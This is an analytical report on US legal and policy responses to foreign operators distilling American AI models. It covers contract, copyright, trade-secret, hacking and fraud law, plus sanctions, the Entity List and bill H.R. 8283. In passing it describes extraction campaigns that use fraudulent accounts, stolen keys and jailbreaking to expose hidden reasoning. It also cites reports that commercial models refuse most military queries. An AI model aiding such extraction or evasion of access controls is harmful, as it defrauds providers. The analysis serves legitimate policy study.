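| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | intentional access to a computer without authorisation, or beyond it, to obtain information | prosecutors, or a company with at least $5,000 of loss |
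| Wire fraud | a deliberate scheme to get money or property through a lie that mattered, using interstate or foreign communications | prosecutors |

### Breaking the terms of service

The invented company has clearly broken its contract. Variant, an investment firm that wants distillation to remain available to challengers, says in its legal analysis *License to Distill* that Anthropic's terms, besides banning the training of competing models, require accurate account information and forbid customers to resell access or bypass protective measures. Winston & Strawn's *Is AI Distillation by DeepSeek IP Theft?* (2025) noted that OpenAI's terms prohibited automatic extraction of its models' output. Signing up under a false name doesn't release a customer from the terms it accepted.

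The rule against training competitors is easier to challenge than the rules on access. Federal copyright law governs when people may copy a text, and it overrides state-law claims that protect equivalent rights. A defendant would argue that a standard contract forbidding every customer from using text in certain ways amounts to a private copyright. That argument would be harder to make against an access rule, such as one against lying about who you are.

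As a plaintiff, Anthropic would be in an awkward position because it has made the defendant's argument itself. When Reddit sued it for scraping the site in breach of Reddit's user agreement, Anthropic argued that these were really copyright claims and belonged in federal court. In March 2026 a federal judge disagreed and sent the case back to state court. That ruling would help Anthropic, but the defendant would certainly quote Anthropic's earlier argument. A defendant could also argue that selling a product on condition that buyers don't use it to compete restrains trade. It would have to show harm to competition, which may be hard when several companies sell similar models.

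The AI company must then prove a loss. At 5,000 tokens per answer and the current price of Claude Opus 5.5, the operator paid about $84,000 for its million answers. If the operator had told the truth, the AI company would have refused the sale and earned nothing. The real damage is the business the company later loses to the rival model. That damage is difficult to measure, and it comes from the training rather than the false names. X, formerly Twitter, had this problem when it sued Bright Data, which collects data from websites. The court accepted that X's terms bound Bright Data but dismissed the contract claim, because the only damage X had described came from the copying and sale of data.

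Resellers make enforcement harder because a contract binds only those who agreed to it. An AI company has a good claim against a proxy reseller that breaks its terms, but to reach the operator it would have to show that the two acted together. Sarah Tishler, a commercial litigator quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, thinks an American court would struggle to deal with conduct that mostly happens abroad. A company that won would still have to collect the money, and no treaty obliges Chinese courts to enforce American judgments, though they have enforced a few. A judgment would worry Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, more than a start-up with no assets outside China.

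### Who owns an answer?

Copyright would give the AI company a stronger claim than its terms of service if it applied, because it binds people who never accepted any terms. But the company would need to own a copyright in what the operator copied, and the operator copied only the model's answers.

American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. In January of that year, the Copyright Office had concluded that prompts alone generally don't involve enough human contribution to make the user the author. According to Law Journal Newsletters (2025), the Office considered and rejected the argument that foreign distillation of American models was a reason to change the law. Anthropic's terms also give the customer any rights that exist in the output, and in this example the customer is the operator.

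The AI company could argue instead that the answers derive from something it owns, such as the model's weights or its selection of training data. Variant expects both arguments to fail. A training process sets the weights, so they have no human author, and taking nearly everything available on the web involves little creative selection. A student model also probably doesn't copy the teacher's expression when it learns to reason like the teacher. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares this with *Lotus v. Borland*, in which a court treated a spreadsheet program's menu structure as an unprotected method of operation. The high cost of building the teacher doesn't strengthen the company's claim, since the Supreme Court held in *Feist*, a 1991 case about telephone directories, that effort alone isn't enough for copyright.

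The most useful precedent for an AI company is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross was building a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. A contractor had lawyers write legal questions with good and bad answers, using Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of points of law) as a guide. The contractor sold Ross about 25,000 of the resulting memos as training data, according to a 2025 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware. The court ruled against Ross. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld that ruling and rejected Ross's defence of fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. This was the first decision by an American appeals court on fair use in AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

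Ross's conduct closely resembles distillation, because it trained its product on questions and answers drawn from a competitor's product. However, people wrote the headnotes, so Thomson Reuters had a copyright to enforce. An AI company that owns no copyright in its model's answers would lose before the court reached fair use. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court was too generous in protecting even the human-written headnotes. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the Third Circuit also stressed that the case was not about generative AI.

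A related statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, prohibits circumventing digital locks on copyrighted works. It doesn't apply when an operator evades an AI company's controls to collect answers that aren't copyrighted. In October 2026 a California judge let YouTube creators pursue a claim that ByteDance had circumvented some of the site's protections to collect videos for AI training, as Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports, but those creators own the copyright in their videos.

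### Can a company sell its secrets and keep them?

Trade secret law doesn't require a human author. The federal statute counts misrepresentation among the "improper means" of getting a secret, but it allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made. An honest customer who studies answers it has paid for can plausibly claim that protection, though the invented company probably can't, because it lied to get the product.

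The distiller's lie matters only if it obtained a trade secret, though, and the AI company sells answers to anyone with an account. The company's best argument is that a million answers reveal something that a few do not. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the defendants used a bot to collect life insurance quotes from a website where anyone could get a single quote. The Eleventh Circuit allowed a trade secret claim to go forward because they had taken so many quotes that they allegedly captured a valuable part of the underlying database.

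In the Lawfare article *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) doubts that this precedent covers distillation. Compulife had a proprietary database, whereas a language model composes each answer on request. Compulife also alleged that the defendants had copied its software code. An AI company would have to persuade a court that a large collection of answers amounts to the secrets behind them, and Variant notes that no court has accepted this.

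The trade-secret claim is stronger for hidden reasoning. Sokhansanj wrote in July that access to full, non-public reasoning would change the case, but saw no evidence that operators had it. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have reported campaigns aimed at that reasoning. The companies' measures to hide it look like a reasonable effort to keep it secret, and an operator that tricks the model into revealing it gets something no ordinary customer can see. The operator could reply that the reasoning dealt with its own questions and disclosed little about how the company built the model. That is a respectable defence, but an AI company would still have a better case over hidden reasoning than over ordinary answers.

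A trade secret plaintiff would also have to say exactly what the secret was. In early 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI, which concerned former xAI employees, because xAI had not adequately described protectable secrets or how OpenAI had misappropriated them. The judge let xAI try again, according to ALTO Litigation's *February Trade Secrets Litigation Brief*. Sokhansanj mentions another suit, which alleged that jailbreaking, the use of prompts meant to defeat a model's restrictions, was trade secret theft, but the parties settled before the court ruled on that question.

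The Economic Espionage Act makes trade secret theft a crime. One offence covers theft for commercial benefit. The other, which carries heavier penalties, requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer with ties to Chinese technology companies, of both offences. Ding had copied confidential files about Google's AI computing systems, and internal files are much easier to recognise as secrets than model answers sold to the public. In an extraction case, a prosecutor would first have to establish what the secret was. For the heavier charge, the prosecutor would also need evidence that the operator intended or knew that the extraction would benefit the Chinese state. The public accusations do not include such evidence.

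This Act covers conduct abroad if someone commits an act in the United States that furthers the crime, and collecting secrets from American servers would probably qualify. Trade secret theft can also lead to sanctions under a separate statute.

### Getting back in after a ban

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database he was allowed to use for work. The Supreme Court held that misusing the database for another purpose did not "exceed authorized access" under the Act. Under that reading, a customer who signs up honestly and then breaks an AI provider's rule against training a rival model has probably not committed a computer crime.

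The invented company's position is worse because it entered under false names. It could argue that the AI company gave it valid passwords and that anyone with a payment card could have got them. A prosecutor would answer that the AI company refuses to serve Chinese companies, and that this one got in only by pretending to be someone else. *Van Buren* left open whether authorisation depends only on technical barriers or also on contracts and policies, so a court could rule either way on the first set of accounts.

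Accounts opened after a ban are easier to challenge in court. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit found that a company violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to collect data from Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Sokhansanj also cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the Second Circuit upheld the convictions of people who entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. He considers the Act the most promising basis for legal action against mass distillation.

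An AI company could easily strengthen its case by writing to every operator it has identified to withdraw permission to use its models. It would still have to prove that the same operator was behind any later accounts, which is difficult if a reseller holds them.

Stolen credentials would remove much of this uncertainty. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a report in The Hacker News, says the campaigns Anthropic described in September used fraudulent accounts, stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys. An API key works much like a password, and using someone else's without permission resembles the conduct in *Cuomo*, whether or not the AI company had banned anyone. However, this detail is third-hand, and a prosecutor would need to connect particular keys to a particular operator.

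To sue, the company must also show at least $5,000 in loss, a threshold that doesn't apply to the basic criminal offence. Investigating a campaign would cost far more than that, but courts disagree about whether such costs count when the computers are undamaged. A claim of trespass against the servers would probably fail for lack of harm, since a paying customer's requests only use capacity that the company wanted to sell.

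### Paying full price under a false name

Wire fraud fits the invented company's conduct better than hacking does. The company lied over the internet about who it was to get something valuable, and the lie mattered because the AI company would otherwise have turned it away.

The obvious defence to a fraud charge is that the extractor paid full price and cheated nobody. The Supreme Court rejected much of that defence in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025). A contractor had won painting work on public structures in Philadelphia by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. It did the painting the state had paid for, but the Court upheld the fraud conviction, holding that someone who obtains money or property through an important lie can be guilty without meaning to leave the victim poorer.

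Unlike the contractor, though, the operator obtained answers rather than money. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Court held that depriving someone of information they need for a business decision is not taking property. A prosecutor therefore couldn't rely on the AI company's lost chance to choose its customers. The better theory is that the operator took computing time, which the company sells by the token. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Court accepted that a scheme to take employees' paid labour can be property fraud if obtaining that labour is the aim of the scheme. Computing time seems close enough to labour for the same reasoning to apply, but no court has applied it to a model's output.

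Prosecutors may have an easier case against some operators. If a team shared one flat-rate subscription while claiming to be a single user, it avoided fees it would otherwise have owed. Paying with a stolen card is fraud under any legal theory.

Prosecutors bring fraud charges against people outside the country when police can arrest them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announced such a case in November, unrelated to distillation, over an alleged $129 million fraud on companies. Engineers who stay in China face little risk because China has no extradition treaty with the United States. To indict them, prosecutors would have to name the accounts, dates and lies they meant to prove, which the security agencies' September advisory did not do.

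### The same answers without the lie

Now suppose that the company opens no accounts and instead buys its million answers from American programmers, who collected them under their own names in the course of their work. The student model learns as much as before. Such a purchase is plausible because, according to ClawBeat's summary, operators bought user transcripts from resellers.

The law applies far less to this version. The programmers may have broken their own contracts, but the company never agreed to those terms. It has not entered the AI company's computers or lied to the AI company, and nobody owns a copyright in most of the answers. A trade secret claim would also be weak unless the transcripts contain hidden reasoning. American law therefore covers the fraud much more clearly than the copying. Breach of the access terms is the easiest claim to prove, and wire fraud is probably the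 most serious charge with a good chance of success.

Whether Congress should close this gap is a separate question. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* objects that distillers acquire abilities without investing correspondingly in research, computing power or safety. The same objection applies to the company that buys transcripts, but current law does not generally forbid competitors to benefit from one another's spending. Sokhansanj opposes a new property right in outputs because it would let the leading AI companies learn from everyone else while stopping others from learning from them. Guan's 2025 reform proposal would explicitly legalise good-faith reverse engineering of publicly available outputs and treat illicit distillation separately.

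### Did the American companies do the same thing?

American AI companies trained their own models on other people's books, articles and websites, often without permission. Georgetown law professor Anupam Chander told NPR (which Anthropic helps to fund) that the companies themselves have argued that learning from others' copyrighted work is fair use. Fortune (2026) contrasted Anthropic's complaint about distillation with the $1.5 billion it had agreed to pay to settle authors' claims that it downloaded pirated books. In August, units of Sony Music and Warner Music sued Anthropic over what they called one of history's largest thefts of intellectual property, according to Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026).

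*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a *Global Times* article, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" that other companies need to climb.

This is a convincing answer to the complaint about copying. The authors in *Bartz v. Anthropic* had a better legal claim than Anthropic has, because they owned the copyright in their books. The judge accepted Anthropic's defence that training on books was fair use, and the settlement dealt with how the company had obtained the pirated copies. Having relied on that defence, Anthropic can't consistently describe training on its own model's answers as theft.

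The usual reply is that operators use deceit and evasion. CNAS defines adversarial distillation by unauthorised access, including the use of false credentials and the evasion of identity or geographic controls. This definition distinguishes an operator with thousands of fake accounts from a company that reads public web pages. IAPS defines it less carefully, by an intent to extract abilities in breach of the terms of service. Many websites' terms also forbid automated collection, so the IAPS definition would also cover much American scraping.

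Even the stricter test doesn't clear the American companies of everything. Reddit alleges that Anthropic bypassed Reddit's safeguards and made misrepresentations to collect its users' posts. Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reports that in another case this summer, a Manhattan judge let most of Reddit's claims proceed against SerpApi, which Reddit accuses of scraping its content to sell to the AI company Perplexity. If evasion is the wrong, American companies should answer for it too, and these lawsuits are one way to make them.

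None of this gives an operator a defence to fraud, since a victim's misconduct towards others doesn't entitle anyone to deceive it. The objection is stronger against a new law that would prohibit the copying itself, because such a law could give a model's answers more protection from AI training than the judge in *Bartz* gave the books the model learned from.

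## Which government penalties could be aimed at the operators?

The US government can cut a foreign company off from American technology, investors and banks without first proving anything in court. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have done this to any operator over distillation. Officials have publicly named companies and threatened sanctions, and a House committee has approved a bill that would require a formal investigation, a public list of offenders and a vote on export restrictions.

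Officials already have five instruments, which differ most in what they must show and in how a company can escape.

| Penalty | What triggers it | Who decides | What it does | How a company gets out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public naming | no legal test | any agency | nothing in law | no dedicated procedure |
| Entity List | reasonable cause to believe the company acts, or may act, against US security or foreign policy | a committee of several departments | bars supply of controlled American items without a licence | written request, which the committee must approve unanimously |
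| Blocking sanctions | conduct described in an executive order that declares an emergency | the President, then usually the Treasury | freezes property and bars almost all dealings with Americans | petition to the Treasury, or a lawsuit |
| Investment ban on Chinese military companies | work in China's defence or surveillance technology sector | the Treasury | stops Americans from buying the company's traded securities | petition to the Treasury, or a lawsuit |
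| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 | significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens the country's security or economy | the President | imposes at least five penalties from a menu of twelve | the President certifies to Congress that the conduct has stopped |

### Public naming

An agency can publicly accuse a company without a legal finding. The accusation prohibits nothing, but it can scare off customers and prepare other governments for stronger measures. In April, the State Department told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it also sent a formal message to Beijing, as Just Security notes. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further by naming six companies in an advisory that anyone may share.

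The impossible dates in that advisory illustrate the drawback. A company that believes an agency has wrongly accused it has no dedicated procedure for having the claim reviewed, and officials face few consequences for leaving a mistake uncorrected.

### The Entity List

The Entity List is an export control, so it does not fine a company or freeze its money. Anyone supplying a listed company with goods, software or technology covered by American export rules needs a licence, and the Commerce Department usually reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Americans may still buy the company's services or download its models.

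The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. Its members come from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. They need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company is involved in activity against American security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. That standard can require little. In November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the committee listed seven companies in Southeast Asia because of a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. The committee did not state in the published rule that any of them had done so.

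Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that the February disclosures already appear to meet this standard for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. That is probably right, because good evidence that a company had used thousands of false accounts to get around a ban on Chinese customers would likely be enough. The committee would not have to show that Claude's answers trained a particular Chinese model, the point on which the public evidence is weakest.

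A company can ask the committee in writing to take it off the list, but removal requires a unanimous vote, so a single department can block it. Adding a company requires only a majority. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from the main statute used to challenge federal agencies in court. The textile maker Changji Esquel sued anyway over its 2020 listing, and in 2022 an appeals court refused to suspend the listing.

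This committee has already dealt with three of the six accused operators, though apparently not over distillation. In January 2025 it listed Z.ai, under its older name, Zhipu, for helping to modernise China's military through AI. The September advisory accuses Z.ai of distilling American models released after that listing, such as GPT-5.5.

An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. The administration then held off because it did not want to raise tensions with Beijing. The committee's approval came before the February disclosures, and officials' public complaint about DeepSeek had been that it supported China's military and intelligence services. China's foreign ministry said it opposed the "abusing"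 of the Entity List, and experts quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) called the delay a positive signal. The obstacle to listing DeepSeek therefore seems to be a lack of presidential approval more than a lack of evidence or legal power.

A more recent case involves Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore and one of the seven companies listed in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Caixin's *美国将Megaspeed等东南亚公司加入出口管制黑名单 其中一家与阿里关联* (2026) reports that Alibaba denied Apex had ever transferred controlled chips and promised to defend its rights by legal means. The listing concerned chips, does not cover Alibaba itself, and has no stated connection with Anthropic's accusation.

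Companies can also use subsidiaries to get around a listing. The risk-intelligence company Kharon found that listed Chinese technology companies had set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks, according to Just Security. The Commerce Department wrote a rule to extend each listing automatically to companies at least half owned by a listed one, but suspended it until November 2026 under a trade truce with China.

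Commerce has been more willing to act on chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences that limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of American computing power in overseas data centres, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule may hurt the operators more than anything else Washington has done this year, but it targets Chinese companies' computing power in general rather than punishing extraction.

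### Blocking sanctions

Blocking sanctions are much more severe. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the President can declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat largely from abroad. An executive order then describes the conduct to be punished, and the Treasury usually decides who has engaged in it. Americans must freeze any of a sanctioned company's property that they hold, and they may not pay the company, sell to it or buy from it. The freeze also covers any company at least half owned by sanctioned parties, so a new subsidiary offers less protection than it does against the Entity List.

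The penalties for breaking such sanctions apply to whoever does the forbidden business. An American bank that moved money for a sanctioned operator could owe a penalty of twice the value of the transaction, and an employee who wilfully made the transfer could face up to 20 years in prison.

A 2015 US executive order, since amended, already allows sanctions for some cyber-enabled theft. According to Just Security, it might cover model extraction, but a new order written for the purpose would be better. The existing order allows only a full asset freeze, while a new one could include lesser penalties, such as barring American cloud companies from renting a named operator the computing power to train models.

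A sanctioned company can petition the Treasury for removal from the sanctions list. It can argue that the Treasury got the facts wrong or that the company has since changed, and offer to stop the conduct or dismiss the people responsible. It can also sue, but judges usually defer to the government on national security and may read classified evidence that the company never sees.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on 21 July, during the debate that followed the release of Kimi K3. According to Fedasiuk, he threatened Chinese companies found to have built their models on "theft" and said the government was finding "watermarks" of American language models on many Chinese ones. The threat matters because Bessent's department runs most sanctions programmes. In the technical sense, a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer deliberately puts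 into a model's text. Finding one in a student model would be good evidence that it had trained on that developer's outputs, but would not show who had collected those outputs or whether the collectors had used false accounts. Bessent may instead have meant a looser resemblance, which is much weaker evidence. The Treasury does not appear to have sanctioned any operator since.

### Keeping out American investors

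The Treasury also keeps a list of companies in what it calls the Chinese military-industrial complex, whose publicly traded shares and bonds Americans may not buy. Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax all have publicly traded shares, so the ban could affect them directly. It would do little to a company that raises money privately.

To add the company to this list, the Treasury would have to find that it operates in China's defence or surveillance technology sector. Extraction is not a ground for listing. According to Just Security, officials could make the case by citing China's policy of sharing civilian technology with the military and the army's purchases. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, has documented dozens of military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models.

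Those contracts may not be strong enough evidence, because a contractor can build a system on an open-weight model without the developer's help. The government has lost a similar case. In January 2021 the Pentagon put the phone maker Xiaomi on an earlier version of the list, citing evidence that included a state award to its founder and the company's investments in 5G and AI. A federal judge suspended the designation two months later because the evidence was so weak, and the Pentagon dropped it.

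The Pentagon has another list, under Section 1260H of the defence act for 2021, of companies it considers Chinese military companies. Restrictions on buying from these companies begin in 2026 and 2027. In December 2025, some members of Congress asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek. An operator presumably sells little to the Pentagon, so it would lose few sales there if listed, but the label might put off investors and universities in other countries.

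### The trade secrets statute

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 seems at first to fit extraction best. It requires the President to report to Congress each year on foreign people and companies that have knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft threatens national security or the economy. For each company named, he must choose at least five of twelve penalties, which include blocking sanctions, an Entity List entry and a ban on loans from American banks. He can waive the penalties in the national interest or end them by certifying to Congress that the company has stopped, which gives the company a clearer way to get them lifted than the other instruments do.

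The words "benefited from" are useful because they could cover operators who buy what somebody else has collected. But the President would still have to find that someone had stolen a trade secret, and it is doubtful that ordinary model answers qualify. Just Security advises against starting with this Act for that reason, and because the government can impose mostly the same penalties on firmer legal ground.

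### What the White House memorandum orders

The White House memo that Kratsios signed on 23 April, National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4), commits the administration to telling American AI companies about foreign extraction attempts, including who is behind them and how they work. The administration also commits to helping the companies coordinate and to developing good defensive practice with them. Its only commitment on penalties is to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

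That wording does not require any department to penalize anyone. In a follow-up memo, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) identified three omissions in NSTM-4. The document does not link extraction to chip export controls, although an operator needs chips to train on what it collects. It does not address the possibility that operators will rent American chips in other countries. It also does not specify which legal powers the government would use against operators or how it would enforce any penalty. IAPS wanted the White House to name those powers publicly.

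The September advisory delivered some of what the memorandum promised on information and defence, but the administration has not taken a comparable step on accountability.

### What H.R. 8283 would do

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, on 15 April. The bill would mainly require the government to investigate, publish names and decide whether to use its existing export controls and sanctions. It would not make extraction a crime or set a fine for it.

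The bill defines a "model extraction attack" broadly. An attack need only meet one of three tests: getting round access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms that forbid training on the outputs. There is no minimum number of requests. Officials may infer the purpose of the requests from their volume, structure, coordination or timing, from a focus on particular abilities, from the coordinated use of several accounts, or from a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic relied on many of the same signs in February. They are reasonable evidence, though a large business with several accounts and a repetitive task might show most of them.

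The bill's "entities of concern" include everyone in China and Russia, and any foreign person anywhere who conducts a model extraction attack. Suppose a start-up in Paris opens one account with an American AI company in its own name, pays its bills, and trains a small model on a few hundred answers in breach of the terms. The U.S. House of Representatives text would make that start-up an entity of concern, and the President could freeze its American property. A President is unlikely to do so, but the bill could have excluded such cases and doesn't.

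The bill also does not cover some more important conduct. An operator that buys transcripts from American programmers, as in the earlier example, has not queried the model itself, so it would probably fall outside the definition unless officials could show that it had directed the programmers. The programmers would not be covered either, because they are not foreign. The bill covers account resellers separately, as "fraudulent account network providers", but only if they are foreign and knowingly help entities of concern evade location restrictions. It exempts services that only help people in China reach the internet for free expression, which should protect ordinary virtual private networks.

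The government would have 180 days from enactment to determine who has conducted extraction attacks and who has supplied the accounts. It would also have to identify any Chinese or Russian government agency that had given them material assistance. This could be the most valuable part of the bill, because the public evidence of state backing is poor. Within 210 days, the Commerce Department would have to send Congress an unclassified report, with a classified annex if necessary, and publish advice on defences. It would update the report annually for three years.

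A public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" would name the people and companies that had conducted or directed attacks in the past year. The government could display it for up to five years but could not reveal an AI company's confidential information without permission. The bill has no procedure for contesting an entry. The list also does not clearly cover resellers, who may supply accounts without conducting or directing an attack.

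The End-User Review Committee would also have to vote on additions to the Entity List within the same 210 days. The text requires a vote on entities identified through the later, routine assessments, which cover only attacks that take place after the first investigation is complete. Read literally, the clause would apply only to attacks that occurred, and that officials detected, in the month or so between the two deadlines, so it would not require a vote on anything the six companies did between 2024 and 2026. Just Security and IAPS both describe the vote more broadly, as covering the entities that the first investigation identifies.

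That could be a deliberate amnesty for companies that stop, but a drafting mistake seems more likely, since an amnesty would be unlikely to have a deadline that leaves so little time to detect new attacks. The committee could still list the older offenders under its existing powers. The power to freeze property does not have this gap, because it covers entities from the first investigation as well as later ones. However, the President "may" use that power but does not have to, and the bill's penalties apply to people who violate the freeze.

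Just Security defends leaving sanctions to the President's discretion because, if they were automatic, he could not offer to withhold them from a company that agreed to stop. The argument is sound but incomplete, since the same discretion has already allowed the administration to leave DeepSeek off the Entity List for about a year after a committee approved adding it.

### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 on 22 April. It first adopted an amendment from Huizenga that moved the State Department's duties to Commerce, which already runs the Entity List. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) put the cost at $35 million from 2026 to 2031, assuming Congress appropriates the money.

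The bill has not become law. In June Huizenga tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which attracts proposals that might not pass alone because Congress passes it almost every year. His amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have added the whole bill as a separate division, with Commerce in charge. It kept the odd wording on the Entity List vote.

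Members file many more amendments than the House considers, so the filing alone does not show that the proposal progressed. Cooper and Burke (2026) record in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill by mid-October. It is unclear whether the House version included Huizenga's text. On 15 November, a student magazine article by Hansen (2026), *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the act and calling for Entity List action against the operators.

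The bill's supporters include FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the think tank FDD. It argues that China gets round American chip controls by distilling closed models instead of training its own, and that the bill would close this loophole. FDD Action overstates how far distillation replaces training, since the accused companies do a great deal of their own. In June it also publicised a coalition letter that asked congressional leaders to put AI export controls in the defence bill.

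### Four criticisms of the bill

The most detailed criticism of the bill comes from Maldonado's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, written for the Center for Data Innovation. Maldonado wants Congress to pass the bill, but only after four changes.

Her main objection is that the definition relies on terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies, change often and forbid some things that pose little security risk. A company could widen the scope of federal sanctions by changing its terms. She would define the offence as intentional account fraud combined with a systematic effort to extract a model's capabilities.

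The bill excludes training that complies with the owner's terms or has the owner's permission, and it describes such training as legitimate research. But this still lets the AI company decide what is legitimate. To fix this, Congress would have to rewrite both the test about terms and the test about evading access controls. Deleting the first would not be enough, because the second also covers "contractual" controls.

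Maldonado also objects that officials would probably base the public list on what AI companies told them, without independent verification, and could harm an organisation that had done nothing wrong. She asks for a public summary of the evidence for each name, with secret sources removed. Just Security argues that regular investigations and unclassified reports would reveal some of the evidence that agencies now withhold. The reports might do so, but the bill does not require them to explain each entry on the list. The mistakes in the September advisory strongly support Maldonado's proposal, because anyone with a list of release dates could have caught them. If the government published the models and dates involved, a company could check its own entry for similar mistakes.

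Her third request is explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing. The bill covers only attacks on closed models, so it already excludes distilling open-weight ones. Academics and security testers have less protection. A researcher in Toronto who uses several accounts to study whether a closed model can be copied might break the model's terms of use and meet the bill's definition, even if nobody releases the student model.

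Maldonado's last criticism concerns the government's own conduct. In a 2026 strategy, the Defense Department seeks AI models without usage policies that might limit lawful military uses, while some research has found that commercial models refuse up to 98% of certain military queries. Maldonado thinks this will tempt the government to use training to get around the models' restrictions, and she wants it to explain how that would fit the standards it sets for others. She accepts that modifying a model the government has lawfully bought is quite different from fraud. This is her weakest objection to the bill, because the bill applies only to foreigners, but having an answer would help the government persuade allies.

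She also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways to detect extraction. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported in October that members of both parties had proposed a separate bill to develop guidance on these attacks. The guidance would help AI companies defend themselves even if Congress never agrees on penalties.

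### Which conduct, and which penalty first?

The proposals agree that Washington should penalise operators. Just Security's plan focuses on the order of the penalties, IAPS on filling gaps in the law, and Fedasiuk on choosing the right offence.

A Just Security contributor who works at the Law Reform Institute proposes first putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, with an exception for talks on AI safety. For those three companies, the listing would reverse a January decision to review some exports of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. If extraction continued, the President would issue a new sanctions order. The Treasury could then freeze the property of executives and engineers involved in the campaigns, and of the resellers, while the companies themselves would face limits on American cloud services and investment. The last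 step would be full blocking sanctions on the companies and a threat to sanction foreign cloud providers that kept serving them.

Governments could impose penalties in stages, because a company has little reason to change once it has received the maximum penalty. Each stage would come with conditions for relief, such as a verifiable commitment to stop the campaigns and dismantle the false accounts. Compliance would be hard to verify, because an AI company can see when known accounts become inactive but can't easily tell whether the operator has stopped or moved to a reseller that is harder to detect. The plan would need another check, perhaps an independent review of training records, which an operator might well refuse.

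IAPS also recommends the Entity List, but unlike Just Security, it would use the trade secrets statute as well. To overcome the legal doubt, it wants H.R. 8283 to deem every identified attacker to have engaged in activity connected to significant trade secret theft. Congress could do that, but under the bill's present definition, the change would treat the Paris start-up's breach of contract as trade secret theft for the purpose of sanctions. Congress should narrow the definition before adopting this change.

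IAPS's proposal on government use has a similar flaw. It would forbid federal agencies to use any model developed by an entity of concern, except for national security and research. IAPS justifies the ban by saying that these entities rely on extraction. But the bill counts every company based in China as an entity of concern, so the ban would also cover Chinese developers that nobody has accused. If the aim is to punish extraction, the ban should apply only to companies that the investigation identifies. Less contentiously, IAPS also suggests that departments be able to share the evidence with one another, and that the investigation examine whether antitrust and privacy law prevent AI companies from cooperating.

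Fedasiuk's rule, which punishes fraud but not distillation itself, fits the evidence better than the bill's definition, and he thinks Washington already has the legal powers to apply it. Investigators may be able to prove that a company used false identities on a large scale, but they may never prove how much a student model learned from another model's answers. The rule also avoids penalising foreigners for something that American companies do to one another under their own names.

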